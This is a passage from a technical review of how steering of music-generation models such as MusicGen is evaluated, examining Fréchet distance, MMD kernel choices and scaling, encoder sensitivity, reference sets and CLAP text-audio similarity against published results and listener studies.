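KAD's kernel also detected the rotation more often with more samples. On CIFAR-10, it did so in 3 of 20 runs with 780 images per side, 17 of 20 with 5,000, and every run with 10,000 or more. The narrow Gaussian detected it in all 20 runs with 2,500 images, while the cubic kernel detected it in only 2 of 5 runs with 20,000. A steering study with 250 clips per class has far fewer samples than any of these tests.

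The choice of bandwidth can also change which of two music models looks better. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski compared clips from MusicGen and Stable Audio with real recordings, using VGGish embeddings. Stable Audio was closer to the recordings in 19 of 20 subsamples at the median bandwidth, but MusicGen was closer in all 20 at the narrow bandwidth. The researchers say their data do not show which order is correct.

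They also ran FD through the same test. With 780 samples, it detected the rotation in all 20 runs for both CLaMP 2 and VGGish, and the mean shift and the contraction in at least 17. This result contrasts with the two-point example. In principle, a Gaussian-kernel MMD can detect any difference between two distributions, while FD detects only differences in means and covariances. But with several hundred samples and default settings, FD can be more sensitive than MMD to a change in covariance.

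These results concern statistical detection. A rotation of the embeddings might correspond to an obvious musical change or an inaudible one, and Radzikowski and Modrzejewski do not present their alterations as models of how generators fail. Still, some alterations resemble possible effects of steering. If steering made all the clips in a genre sound alike, the points in each cluster would move closer together. In a test of this kind of collapse, KAD's kernel detected the change in at least 19 of 20 runs, while KID's kernel usually missed it.

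### The scale of MusicRFM's values

A Gaussian kernel lies between 0 and 1, so each within-set average is at most 1 and the average across sets is at least 0. MMD² therefore cannot exceed 2, but Zhao and colleagues report an MMD of 4.725 for notes steered at η0 = 0.60 together with a second attribute, and 3.44 when they steer every layer at every step with a single direction.

Either Zhao and colleagues used a kernel without an upper limit, such as KID's, or they multiplied the result by some factor. They don't report a kernel, bandwidth or scale factor, but they cite Jayasumana and colleagues for the metric, and CMMD's factor of 1,000 would account for the values. The MMD function in IQA-PyTorch, a library of image-quality metrics, refers to Google's CMMD code and has the same settings as defaults, σ = 10 and a scale of 1,000 (*Source code for pyiqa.archs.fid_arch*). If Zhao and colleagues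 used these settings, 4.725 stands for an MMD² of 0.004725. This is an inference from their citation, and the call to the MMD function in their evaluation code would confirm or refute it.

If the audio embeddings also have length 1, σ = 10 is wide enough for the approximation from the means to apply. The reported MMD would then be 1,000 × ‖μs − μu‖²/100, or ten times the squared distance between the average steered and unsteered embeddings. The value of 4.725 would correspond to a squared distance of 0.47.

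Zhao and colleagues' results are consistent with this reading. If both distances use the same encoder, FD must be at least as large as the squared distance between the means, apart from small sampling effects, because that is its first term. One tenth of the reported MMD, the implied first term, is smaller than FD throughout their results. For the pair of attributes above, it is 0.47 and FD is 0.927.

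The smallest MMD values may be mostly noise, depending on the estimator. In the chord experiments, MMD goes from 0.063 to 0.086, 0.040 and 0.095 as steering strength rises, with no steady trend. Under CMMD's settings, an estimator that includes each clip's comparison with itself would give an MMD of up to about 0.08 between two unsteered batches of 250 clips. The unbiased estimator, which leaves out these self-comparisons, would give zero on average.

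### Whether reporting both is redundant

One reviewer of MusicRFM called it "a bit redundant" to report both FD and MMD. Zhao and colleagues replied that two earlier papers on music generation, *Presto!* and *Diff-a-Riff*, had reported both. They also cited *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* and a benchmark of music models by Grötschla and colleagues as evidence that the two metrics may capture different things.

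Whether FD and MMD rank results similarly depends on the kernel. *Scaling Quantum Machine Learning without Tricks* (2026), a study of image generation, compares the two across its experiments. Their rank correlation was about 0.8 when MMD used a linear or Gaussian kernel, and 0.0 when it used a quadratic kernel. The authors advise caution because these correlations combine results from different datasets. FD and MMD were also computed against different reference images.

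In MusicRFM's results, the two distances sometimes rank the same conditions in opposite orders. For intervals, writing the target into the prompt gives an FD of 0.082 and an MMD of 0.216, while steering alone at η0 = 0.15 gives an FD of 0.110 and an MMD of 0.078. The prompted clips are therefore closer to the original music by FD, but the steered clips are closer by MMD. The same reversal occurs for notes and chords, but not for scales, where the prompted clips are further from the original music by both measures.

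The table below splits FD into two parts, on the assumption that Zhao and colleagues used CMMD's settings and a single encoder. The implied shift is a tenth of the MMD, and the remainder is FD minus that shift. All steering is at η0 = 0.15.

| Category | Condition | FD | MMD | Implied shift of the mean (squared) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Prompt only | 0.082 | 0.216 | 0.022 | 0.060 |
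| Intervals | Steering only | 0.110 | 0.078 | 0.008 | 0.102 |
| Intervals | Both | 0.078 | 0.184 | 0.018 | 0.060 |
| Notes | Prompt only | 0.107 | 0.414 | 0.041 | 0.066 |
| Notes | Steering only | 0.113 | 0.052 | 0.005 | 0.108 |
| Notes | Both | 0.108 | 0.438 | 0.044 | 0.064 |
| Chords | Prompt only | 0.069 | 0.078 | 0.008 | 0.061 |
| Chords | Steering only | 0.116 | 0.063 | 0.006 | 0.110 |
| Chords | Both | 0.074 | 0.120 | 0.012 | 0.062 |

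On this reading, prompting moves the average embedding further than weak steering does, but the rest of the FD, which comes from sampling error and differences in covariance, is larger for the steered clips. MMD measures only the shift in the average, while FD adds the two parts together, so the two metrics can rank prompting and weak steering in opposite orders.

One possible reason prompting moves the average more is that every prompt in a category gains the same kind of phrase, such as "Note: C♯", and any such phrase pushes the music the same way, perhaps toward sparser arrangements. Steering toward twelve different notes pushes the music in twelve directions, and these shifts would partly cancel if Zhao and colleagues pooled the clips before computing the distances.

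The larger remainder for steering seems more likely to come from a difference in processing between the original steering runs and the later runs with prompts than from weak steering changing the variety of the music even where it barely moves the average. Fewer clips in the original runs would have raised FD without raising an unbiased MMD. If steering itself added about 0.04 to the remainder, some of that increase should also appear when the same steering is added to the prompts. Instead, the remainder stays almost unchanged, at 0.060 for intervals and about 0.06 for notes and chords.

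If these assumptions hold, the reviewer was largely right about MusicRFM, since its MMD would nearly duplicate one of the two terms of FD. MMD is still useful because it separates a shift in the mean from other changes, but reporting the two terms of FD separately would give the same information without a kernel or a scale factor. An MMD with a narrower bandwidth would add new information, because it could detect changes in the shape of the distribution that leave its mean and covariance unchanged.

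## How the encoder and the unsteered reference shape both distances

FD and MMD compare embeddings, so a change in the sound that leaves the embeddings the same does not affect either distance. If steering raises every melody by a semitone but the encoder produces the same embeddings for the original and raised versions, the steered and unsteered sets have equal means, covariances and pairwise similarities, and both distances stay at the noise floor. More clips or a better kernel would not reveal the change, because the encoder has already removed it.

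An encoder's training task largely determines which features of the audio it keeps. A speech recogniser must produce the same transcript for a high voice and a low one, so training pushes it to discard pitch. An audio codec must rebuild the waveform, so it keeps fine acoustic detail. The distances also depend on the reference set, which in a steering study is usually the model's unsteered output but could be real music.

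### What six encoders register

Jeong (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance*, measured what six encoders keep. The test material was 2,620 speech recordings and 2,000 environmental sounds. Jeong altered every clip in a known way, then computed FD between the originals and the altered versions. The alterations fall into four groups:

- mild shifts: pitch up or down by 1 or 2 semitones, and playback at 0.9 or 1.1 times the original speed
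- signal damage: white noise, low-pass filtering and reverberation
- changes of identity: pitch up or down by 4 or 8 semitones, and a reshaped spectrum that makes the source seem a different size
- changes of order: reversing the clip, or cutting it into chunks of 0.1 to 1 second and shuffling them

Raw FD values reached almost 149 with EnCodec but barely reached 1 with CLAP. Jeong therefore took log(1 + FD) and divided it by the largest such value for the same encoder, so 0 means no response and 1 is the encoder's strongest response to any of the alterations.

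| Encoder | Training task | Mild shifts | Signal damage | Identity | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMAE | filling in masked audio | 0.355 | 0.463 | 0.300 | 0.238 |
| EnCodec | compression | 0.149 | 0.450 | 0.254 | 0.042 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | self-supervised learning | 0.233 | 0.420 | 0.294 | 0.170 |
| VGGish | sound classification | 0.420 | 0.380 | 0.445 | 0.140 |
| CLAP | matching audio to text | 0.306 | 0.309 | 0.261 | 0.238 |
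| Whisper | speech recognition | 0.111 | 0.147 | 0.119 | 0.495 |

Jeong calls the four axes recall, precision, semantic alignment and structural alignment. The published recall score is 1 minus the value in the "mild shifts" column, because Jeong counts tolerance of small shifts in pitch and speed as a merit.

For steering toward notes, that tolerance can be a weakness. C and C♯ are one semitone apart, and an upward shift of one semitone scored 0.36 with VGGish but only 0.04 with Whisper. With Whisper embeddings, a method could raise every melody by a semitone and hardly change FD. This is a problem if FD is meant to measure total change, but not if it is meant to measure damage, which should exclude intended changes of pitch.

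VGGish responded 0.6 times as strongly to downward pitch shifts as to upward ones, while EnCodec responded 1.6 times as strongly. Steering up and steering down by the same musical interval could therefore produce different distances.

Encoders should register tempo more easily. All six responded more to the changes in speed than to comparable pitch shifts. This probably explains why CLAP scores higher for the mild shifts, which include speed changes, than for the large identity changes, which do not. But the encoders may be responding partly to the processing itself. Gui and colleagues raised this possibility for pitch shifting, which can leave audible artefacts. Music that a steered model generates at a faster tempo would not have these artefacts.

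Order matters most for chord progressions, because two progressions can contain the same four chords in different orders. EnCodec hardly responded to reordering, and VGGish responded weakly. Whisper responded most to reordering but least to noise, so it could miss the hiss if a steering method filled the music with it. CLAP ranked in the middle on most measures and first on none.

Splitting clips into windows also hides the order of events within a clip, whatever the encoder, because FD and MMD don't depend on the order of the windows. Swapping the two halves of a 30-second clip, for example, would change only the nine of its 21 LAION-CLAP windows that span the join.

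These scores may not carry over to music, which Jeong leaves to future work. A one-semitone shift is a small variation in the sound of a door or a spoken sentence, but in a song it changes the key if every instrument shifts and creates a clash if only one does.

### What tests on music add

Gui and colleagues had already compared encoders on music in 2023 by applying five effects to 100 songs. All the encoders responded somewhat to pitch shifts, and none responded strongly to reverberation. EnCodec was particularly sensitive to distortion and low-pass filtering, which agrees with its high score for signal damage in Jeong's test.

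Gui and colleagues also asked ten listeners to rate the acoustic and musical quality of 300 excerpts. The FD of individual excerpts matched the ratings best when computed with two versions of CLAP, and matched them poorly with VGGish for both kinds of quality. When the researchers scored the MusicCaps excerpts with VGGish, using MusicCaps itself as the reference, four of the five highest distances belonged to bagpipe music. They suggest that sounds a classifier recognises easily may produce unusual embeddings. If so, steering toward bagpipes could greatly raise a VGGish distance without making the music worse.

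*Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* tests how metrics computed with different encoders respond to wrong notes. The researchers randomly altered the pitch and timing of notes in MIDI files and rendered the results as audio. They made eleven sets of 5,000 clips, raising the probability of alteration from set to set, and checked whether each metric ranked the sets in order of corruption. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering. For the corrupted notes, the rank correlation for Fréchet distance averaged 0.44 across encoders, with a standard deviation of 0.57, compared with an average of 0.91 for added noise.

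VGGish performed near chance on this task, and CLAP was weaker than MERT and two music generators used as encoders, Jukebox and MusicGen itself. This comparison used two divergences other than FD. The VGGish result seems to conflict with Jeong's, where VGGish responded strongly to pitch. This may be because shifting the pitch of a whole clip moves its entire spectrum, while scattered wrong notes barely change the overall spectrum.

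*Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) reports that listeners are very sensitive to notes outside the key of a piece. Steering toward C♯ in a song in C major could add such notes, yet the VGGish distance might barely change.

The reference set may have caused part of this weakness. The corrupted clips were synthesised from MIDI, but the reference was FMA-Pop, a collection of real recordings. When the researchers used the least corrupted set as the reference, all but two of the metrics could reach almost perfect performance. The encoders therefore captured more of the wrong notes than the first result suggested, but the large difference between synthesised and recorded music had obscured them. Unsteered outputs have the same advantage as a reference in a steering study, because they come from the same model and prompts as the steered outputs.

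### Three kinds of reference set

| Reference set | What the distance measures | What successful steering should do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered outputs | change | raise it above the noise floor |
| Real recordings | realism | ideally lower it or leave it level |
| Recordings with the target attribute | arrival at the target | lower it |

Unsteered outputs can't stand in for real music. In *MADlibs*, Keating, Schaffer and colleagues (2026) gave MusicGen and two other music models 10,000 prompts from each of five prompting strategies, then compared the outputs with 10,000 human-made tracks on features such as key, tempo and instrumentation. The outputs covered a narrower range than the human-made music, and each model had its own tendencies, such as defaulting to certain tempos, failing to produce silences and overusing standard band line-ups.

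A steering method that broke such a habit would move the generated music away from the unsteered outputs and toward real recordings. For example, one number in the embedding might have the same mean for real music and unsteered clips, but a standard deviation of 1 for real music and 0.8 for unsteered clips. If steering raises the standard deviation to 1, FD from the unsteered clips rises from 0 to 0.04, while FD from real music falls from 0.04 to 0.

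Reference sets of real recordings are biased too. The captions in MusicCaps describe 39% of its excerpts as having low acoustic quality, so a small distance from that set is weak evidence of good sound. Gui and colleagues also tried a reference set of professionally mixed songs, mostly pop and rock. With a version of CLAP as the encoder, the five excerpts closest to this set were all pop or rock, while the five closest to FMA-Pop included jazz and Latin music. A method that steers music toward jazz could therefore look less realistic when compared with the professionally mixed songs than with FMA-Pop.

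### Why a larger distance need not mean damage

If steering works, the distance from unsteered outputs has to rise. At η0 = 0.60, the probe in MusicRFM assigns 82% of clips to their intended notes, compared with one in twelve by chance. If the probe is right, clips steered toward C♯ cannot have the same distribution as unsteered clips. A distance at the noise floor would then mean that the encoder is insensitive to notes or that the sample is too small, so it would not show that steering had preserved the music.

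"Lower is better" therefore holds only between methods that give the same control. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one that follows the target attribute and one that follows everything else, and three methods shift the average by different amounts without changing the spread:

| Method | Shift in the attribute | Shift in everything else | FD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
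| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

A and B give the same control, so B's extra distance of 0.16 is a side effect, and A's lower distance is better. But C has the same distance as A, with less control and a larger side effect. A side effect also doesn't have to make the music worse. If steering toward a note replaces a piano with a guitar, the guitar part may sound just as good.

The results that Zhao and colleagues report for scales show that a larger distance from the reference does not necessarily mean lower quality. The reference in every row of the table, including the rows for chord progressions, is the unsteered output from the original prompts.

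| Target | Condition | FD | MMD | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scales (chance 0.143) | Prompt only | 0.146 | 0.630 | 0.190 |
| Scales | Steering only, η0 = 0.60 | 0.119 | 0.081 | 0.176 |
| Scales | Both, η0 = 0.30 | 0.127 | 0.473 | 0.212 |
| Progressions (chance 0.053) | Prompt only | 0.184 | 0.739 | 0.065 |
| Progressions | Steering only, η0 = 0.45 | 0.173 | 0.443 | 0.096 |

Adding a phrase to the prompt changed the music more than the strongest steering did, by both distances. Distance probably doesn't measure damage, since few people would say that naming a scale in the prompt harms the music more than altering the model's activations does. Zhao and colleagues did tell a reviewer, however, that prompting "can sometimes even impact quality". Their listening test did not include prompted clips, so its results don't establish whether prompting made the music worse.

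The two scale conditions also allow a comparison at nearly equal control. With 250 clips for each of seven scales, the gap between accuracies of 0.190 and 0.176 is about one standard error. Steering looks better in this comparison because it reaches similar accuracy with less change. But both accuracies are within five percentage points of chance, so steering's small distance may mostly mean that it did very little. Its FD was already 0.114 at the weakest setting.

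The results for chord progressions show that a large change in the output can bring almost no control. Prompting moved the outputs further from the unsteered reference than steering at 0.45 did, but probe accuracy was barely above chance. The added phrase evidently changed the music but, judging by the probe results, seldom changed the chord progression.

### Measuring arrival at a target

A reference set with the target attribute avoids some of this ambiguity, because steering should bring the clips closer to that set. In *The Name-Free Gap*, Nagarajan and Dong (2025) used this approach to study musical style, changing the prompt instead of the activations. Their reference sets were fifteen 15-second excerpts each from the singer Billie Eilish and the pianist Ludovico Einaudi. For each artist, they generated clips with MusicGen-small from a plain prompt, the same prompt plus the artist's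 name, and the same prompt plus descriptions such as "breathy lead timbre". Every condition used the same ten random seeds.

Nagarajan and Dong computed FD between the generated clips and the artist's excerpts with both VGGish and CLAP. Prompts with the artist's name gave the lowest distances, followed by prompts with descriptions and then the plain prompt. They also measured the distance from each clip to its nearest excerpt. In one comparison, clips prompted with Billie Eilish's name were slightly farther from their nearest excerpts than clips from the plain prompt, while clips prompted with descriptions were closest. They note that the VGGish and CLAP results did not always agree.

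The FD values are probably heavily biased because they were computed from only ten generated clips and fifteen excerpts. Every condition uses ten clips, so the bias should be similar across conditions, which makes their ranking more credible than the values themselves.

A lower distance could also mean that any longer prompt makes MusicGen sound more like recorded music. Nagarajan and Dong checked this by applying each artist's descriptions to the other artist's prompt. The mismatched descriptions helped less or made the match worse, which is evidence that the descriptions contained information specific to each artist.

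Steering studies could use the same control. For MusicRFM, the reference could be real recordings in a given key from MusicBench, a labelled collection that Zhao and colleagues already used for other experiments. SynTheory would be a poor reference because a clip would get closest to it by sounding like a bare synthesised note.

Even with suitable recordings, the general difference between generated and recorded music may be larger than the effect of steering. *Measuring Audio Prompt Adherence with Distribution-based Embedding Distances* (Grachten, 2024) reports a similar problem in testing whether an instrumental part fits the music it accompanies. Within one music collection, FD and MMD could separate matching parts from parts taken at random from other songs. When the reference came from a different collection, the mismatched parts were sometimes slightly closer to it than the matching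 ones.

Grachten solved this with two reference sets, one of matching parts and one of mismatched parts. Adapted to steering, the score would be

S = (D₀ − D₁) / (D₀ + D₁)

where D₁ is the distance from the steered clips to recordings with the attribute, and D₀ is the distance to similar recordings without it. The score lies between −1 and 1. If unsteered clips are 0.55 from both sets, they score 0. If steering changes the distances to D₁ = 0.50 and D₀ = 0.60, the score rises to 0.09. The gap between generated and recorded music contributes to both distances, so the subtraction removes much of its effect.

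In Grachten's tests, this score fell when the part was shifted in pitch by 1 to 7 semitones or in time by up to 2.5 seconds, even across collections. CLAP embeddings were generally more sensitive than VGGish embeddings. *Accompaniment Prompt Adherence* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, also found that CLAP worked better and reports agreement with listeners' ratings. But adding white noise to the parts changed the scores substantially, so a score of this kind can reflect sound quality as well as whether the output reached the target.

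Distance to the target set also doesn't measure how well the rest of the music was preserved. *Audio-to-Audio via Diffusion Warm Initialization* (2026), which studies converting a recording into another style of sound, therefore pairs FD to the target set with the Jaccard distance between the pitches in the input and those in the output. This distance is 1 minus the number of pitches the two sets share, divided by the number of different pitches across both. If the input uses C, E, G and A and the output uses C, E, G and B, they share three of five pitches, so the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The Jaccard distance here covers only pitch, while LPAPS measures preservation more generally, clip by clip.

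### Pooling several targets into one set

In the earlier tempo example, pooling clips steered in opposite directions hid most of the change. When steering toward either target also causes the same side effect, pooling hides the intended change but keeps the side effect.

Suppose an embedding consists of two uncorrelated numbers, each with variance 1. Steering toward either of two targets raises the first number by 0.3, perhaps because both targets make the arrangement sparser. The second number rises by 0.5 for one target and falls by 0.5 for the other.

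| Set of steered clips | Shift in the mean | FD from unsteered clips |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.34 |
| Target 2 | (0.3, −0.5) | 0.34 |
| Both, pooled | (0.3, 0) | 0.10 |

Almost all of the pooled set's FD comes from the change the two targets share. MMD with a wide bandwidth behaves similarly. With CMMD's settings, MMD would be about 3.3 for each target and 0.9 for the pooled set.

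The cancellation is stronger with more targets. If twelve notes each shift the mean by 0.5 in evenly spread directions, FD is 0.25 for each note but only about 0.0014 for the pooled set. A pooled distance could therefore stay near the noise floor even if steering changed every clip as intended.

This makes pooling misleading as a measure of total change, but it can help find side effects. A change that all twelve notes share survives pooling and is unlikely to be the intended one. Damage that differs from note to note would mostly cancel along with the intended change, so a low pooled distance does not rule it out. Reporting both the pooled and per-note distances, each with its own noise floor, would show how much of the change is specific to the target.

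Pooling the targets might explain a contrast in MusicRFM's results. At η0 = 0.60, steering toward notes reaches 82% accuracy with an FD of 0.180, while steering toward time signatures reaches only 24.5%, against a chance level of 12.5%, with an FD of 0.492. If Zhao and colleagues pooled the targets, the shifts toward different notes may have cancelled out, while steering toward different time signatures may have produced a large side effect common to all of them. Alternatively, the encoder may respond weakly to notes, or a new note may require less change to the music than a new metre. Computing FD separately for each target would test the first explanation, and repeating the calculation with an encoder that is known to be sensitive to individual notes would test the second.

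## CLAP similarity between the output and a text

FD and MMD compare steered clips with other clips. CLAP similarity compares each clip with a text, so it needs no reference set. CLAP stands for contrastive language-audio pretraining. The model has one encoder for audio and another for text, and both return vectors of the same length. The CLAP score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

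CLAP(a, t) = (a · t) / (‖a‖ ‖t‖)

Here a is the embedding of the clip and t is the embedding of the text. The score is 1 when the two point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Some papers, including *Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025), replace negative scores with 0. Steering studies usually report the average score over all the clips in a condition.

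### What the training fixes and what it leaves free

CLAP learns from a large collection of clips with captions. At each training step, the model embeds a batch of clips and their captions and computes the cosine for every combination. For clip i, a softmax then turns its similarities to all the captions into probabilities. The probability of the correct caption is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)

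where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between clip i and caption j, and τ is a learned number called the temperature. Training raises pᵢ for every clip, and does the same in the other direction, from captions to clips.

Suppose a batch has two captions, τ is 0.1, and a clip has a similarity of 0.4 to its own caption and 0.2 to the other. The correct caption gets a probability of 0.88. If the similarities were 0.9 and 0.7, the probability would still be 0.88, because it depends only on the gap between them. This trains CLAP to score matching pairs higher than mismatched ones, but it doesn't set what score a good match should get, so two versions of CLAP can give the same clip and caption quite different scores.

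### Which text to score

Suppose the prompt is "a gentle piano ballad" and the steering target is jazz. Similarity to the original prompt measures adherence, which steering should ideally leave unchanged. Similarity to the word "jazz" measures control, and successful steering should raise it. Similarity to the combined text "a gentle piano ballad, jazz" mixes the two, so it could stay the same if the music became more like jazz and less like a ballad.

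For steering alone, Zhao and colleagues report similarity to the text prompt as a measure of adherence. For the prompted conditions, they do not specify, in the paper or in their replies to reviewers, whether the text they score includes the added hint, such as "Note: C♯". Unsteered clips from the original prompts score 0.332.

| Category | Prompt only | Steering only, η0 = 0.15 | Both, η0 = 0.15 |
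|---|---|---|---|
| Chords | 0.331 | 0.324 | 0.330 |
| Intervals | 0.356 | 0.315 | 0.351 |
| Notes | 0.342 | 0.315 | 0.343 |
| Scales | 0.344 | 0.318 | 0.348 |
| Chord progressions | 0.323 | 0.315 | 0.328 |

The result for intervals is the most suggestive. Naming an interval in the prompt raised the score to 0.356, but probe accuracy was only 0.104, against a chance level of 0.083, so the hint hardly affected the intervals in the music. If Zhao and colleagues scored the music against the original prompt, without the hint, a mostly ineffective instruction made the music fit the rest of the description better. This could happen if, for example, the hint led to sparser arrangements in which the named instruments stood out. But it seems somewhat more likely that the scored text included the hint, and that the extra words moved the text embedding closer to the audio embedding.

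The scores of 0.356 and 0.315 may measure similarity to different texts, so they are not enough to conclude that prompting preserves adherence better than steering. Scoring the same unsteered clips against both versions of each prompt would show how much the hint alone changes the score.

### Genre steering scored by the genre's name

Joe, Harshith and colleagues (2025), in *Genre Controlled Music Generation via Activation Steering*, use CLAP to measure control. They trained linear probes on the activations of MusicGen-small, using 900 ten-second clips each of rock, classical, electronic music and jazz. The weights of a probe gave the steering direction r, which they added at the layer that represented genre best:

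h′ = (h + α · r) / (1 + α)

They tried strengths α from 0.3 to 1.0. For comparison, they generated music from a text prompt describing the target genre, such as "an upbeat electronic track with a catchy beat". They measured how much each method raised the CLAP score for the target genre's name.

The listening test had 24 participants, seven of them with at least three years of formal musical training. Participants heard a steered clip and a prompted clip and chose the one that blended the two genres more coherently. The last two columns of the table give the share of choices that went to the steered clip.

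| Transition | CLAP change, steered | CLAP change, prompted | Trained musicians | Other listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock to classical | +0.1081 | +0.0963 | 80.5% | 72.6% |
| Classical to electronic | +0.2057 | +0.1276 | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Electronic to jazz | −0.0359 | −0.0878 | 78.5% | 69.6% |
| Jazz to rock | +0.1515 | +0.0466 | 80.5% | 70.0% |

In every row, steering has the better CLAP result and most listeners preferred it. Joe and colleagues take this as agreement between the two measures, but the size of the CLAP advantage doesn't match the strength of the preference. Steering's CLAP advantage was smallest for rock to classical, where listeners' preference for it was strongest or tied for strongest. The advantage was largest for classical to electronic, where the preference was weakest in both groups. Four transitions are too few to estimate a correlation. The listeners also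 judged how well the genres blended, whereas a clip that switched completely to the target genre could get a high CLAP score.

In the move from electronic music to jazz, the prompt specified "smooth jazz with a saxophone solo and calm piano", yet the score for jazz fell from 0.352 to 0.264. This prompt is unlikely to have made the music less like jazz, so the metric probably failed here. Joe and colleagues caution that CLAP may respond to timbre, tempo and rhythm that tend to accompany a genre.

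These scores are probably not cosines, either. Joe and colleagues used a zero-shot classification tool from the model library Hugging Face, with the source and target genres as the two labels. Such a tool normally applies a softmax, so the scores for the two genres add up to 1. With a temperature of 0.1, a clip with a cosine of 0.4 to "classical" and 0.3 to "electronic" would score 0.27 for electronic. If steering lowered the first cosine to 0.3 and left the second unchanged, the electronic score would rise to 0.50, even though the music had become less classical and no more electronic. Reporting the two raw cosines would show whether steering moved the music toward the target genre or only away from the source genre.

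### The argument from a flat score

In MusicRFM, CLAP similarity has the opposite role, because a good result is one that hardly changes. Zhao and colleagues' abstract reports that note accuracy rose from 0.23 to 0.82 while adherence stayed within about 0.02 of the unsteered baseline. They describe this as a "minimal impact on prompt fidelity". (Their results give a slightly larger difference at that accuracy, 0.029, since the score fell from 0.332 to 0.303.)

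The conclusion depends on the unstated premise that CLAP similarity would have fallen further if the music had stopped following the prompt. Whether this is true depends on how the music departed from the prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for a distorted guitar over a clean piano. The score should fall if steering turned the music into a choir, but it might stay the same if steering moved the distortion from the guitar to the piano, even though the music would no longer fit the prompt.

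Small differences are also hard to separate from noise. When Zhao and colleagues steered on only 15% of steps, the score was 0.348, higher than with no steering. Steering toward a single note is unlikely to have improved adherence, so scores may vary by 0.01 or 0.02 between runs for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

A flat score is also weak evidence of how the music sounds. One reviewer told Zhao and colleagues that the clips on their demo page seemed well controlled but musically harmed, although the table of results suggested good quality and weak control. This was one listener's impression of a few examples, and Zhao and colleagues responded by adding more. Still, the cosine formula allows a clip to sound worse while its score stays the same.

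### Swapping the attributes of two instruments

Cheng and Lerch (2026), in *Don't CLAP*, tested directly whether the score registers which instrument has which attribute. They took 400 ten-second excerpts of real recordings, partly from the Song Describer collection that also supplied MusicRFM's prompts. An annotator named two instruments in each excerpt and recorded one property:

- the timbre of each instrument, such as distorted or clean (140 excerpts)
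- which instrument plays the melody and which accompanies (123 excerpts)
- which instrument enters first (137 excerpts)

For each excerpt, Cheng and Lerch wrote a correct caption and a false one with the two instruments swapped, such as "the guitar enters before the piano" and "the piano enters before the guitar". With two phrasings of each pair, they had 800 pairs, and they counted how often the recording scored higher against the correct caption. Because both captions contain the same words, a model that ignored word order would be right half the time.

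The four models tested were LAION-CLAP, Microsoft's MS-CLAP and two newer music-text models, MuQ-MuLan and CLaMP 3. Their accuracies averaged over the three properties ranged from 0.431 to 0.519, so none was reliably better than guessing. Results varied more on individual properties. On the melody and accompaniment property, MuQ-MuLan and MS-CLAP reached 0.642 and 0.630, while CLaMP 3 scored 0.337. An accuracy that far below chance means that CLaMP 3 systematically gave the false caption the higher score.

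Cheng and Lerch also measured the median cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between caption embeddings. Depending on the model, it was 0.007 to 0.030 between a caption and its swapped version, and 0.062 to 0.122 between a caption and a paraphrase with the same meaning. Replacing words with synonyms therefore moved the embedding further than reversing the meaning did.

The two captions could still be distinguishable despite this closeness. Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine distance of 0.007 are about 0.12 apart, so their scores against a suitable audio embedding could in principle differ by that much. Cheng and Lerch also cite work on CLIP, the image counterpart of CLAP, in which the text and image embeddings each preserved which attributes belonged to which objects, but comparing the two embeddings lost this information. The accuracies near chance are stronger evidence than the closeness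 of the captions, because they come from the same comparison as the CLAP score.

The training task is one possible explanation. A model can usually pick the right caption from many about unrelated pieces by relying on the instruments and general style, so it rarely needs to know which instrument is distorted. Cheng and Lerch suggest this explanation, and also that much of the training text may consist of tags and short phrases, but they did not test either.

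One of their experiments is especially relevant to steering, which changes the audio but not the prompt. They took 300 pairs of instruments from multitrack recordings and made two mixes of each pair, silencing a different instrument for the first five seconds of each mix. Each mix had its own matching caption saying which instrument entered first. LAION-CLAP chose correctly 50.8% of the time, and none of the four models exceeded 53.8%. If steering changed the order in which instruments entered, CLAP similarity would be very unlikely to show it.

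These experiments used the LAION-CLAP checkpoint for music, while Zhao and colleagues used 630k-audioset-fusion-best, which was trained on general audio. The general checkpoint might do better or worse, but it was trained with the same kind of contrastive objective. Cheng and Lerch note that Ghosh and colleagues had earlier found similar weaknesses for everyday sounds.

### Agreement with listeners

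Takano and colleagues measured how well CLAP scores agree with human ratings in RELATE, a dataset in which listeners rate how well a text describes a sound, from 0 to 10. Their test set had 2,405 text-sound pairs with about four ratings each, and included both recorded and generated sounds. The rank correlation between the CLAP scores and the average ratings was 0.280 for LAION-CLAP and 0.278 for MS-CLAP.

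CLAP scores correlated less with listeners' ratings within one model's output than across models, which matters for steering studies because they compare clips from a single model. For LAION-CLAP, the correlation was 0.338 across all the generated sounds, but ranged from 0.144 (Tango 2) to 0.332 (AudioLDM 2) within a single generator's output. Among pairs that listeners rated above 5, it was 0.162. CLAP is therefore better at separating clear matches from clear mismatches than at ranking clips that all match fairly well.

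Takano and colleagues then fine-tuned LAION-CLAP on 1,925 rated pairs, and the correlation rose to 0.457. In *AQAScore*, Kuan, Chang and Lee (2026) replace the cosine with a score from an audio-language model, which accepts sound as well as text. They ask the model whether a clip contains the sound events in the description, then divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

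| Metric on RELATE | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order as listeners' ratings | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP | 0.280 | 60% | Takano and colleagues |
| LAION-CLAP fine-tuned on ratings | 0.457 | 66% | Takano and colleagues |
| CLAP, best of five checkpoints | 0.432 | 65% | Kuan and colleagues |
| AQAScore with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.556 | 70% | Kuan and colleagues |

The percentages are approximate conversions from Kendall's τ, another rank correlation that both papers report. Each is the chance that the metric and the listeners agree on which of two examples is the better match, so guessing would give 50%.

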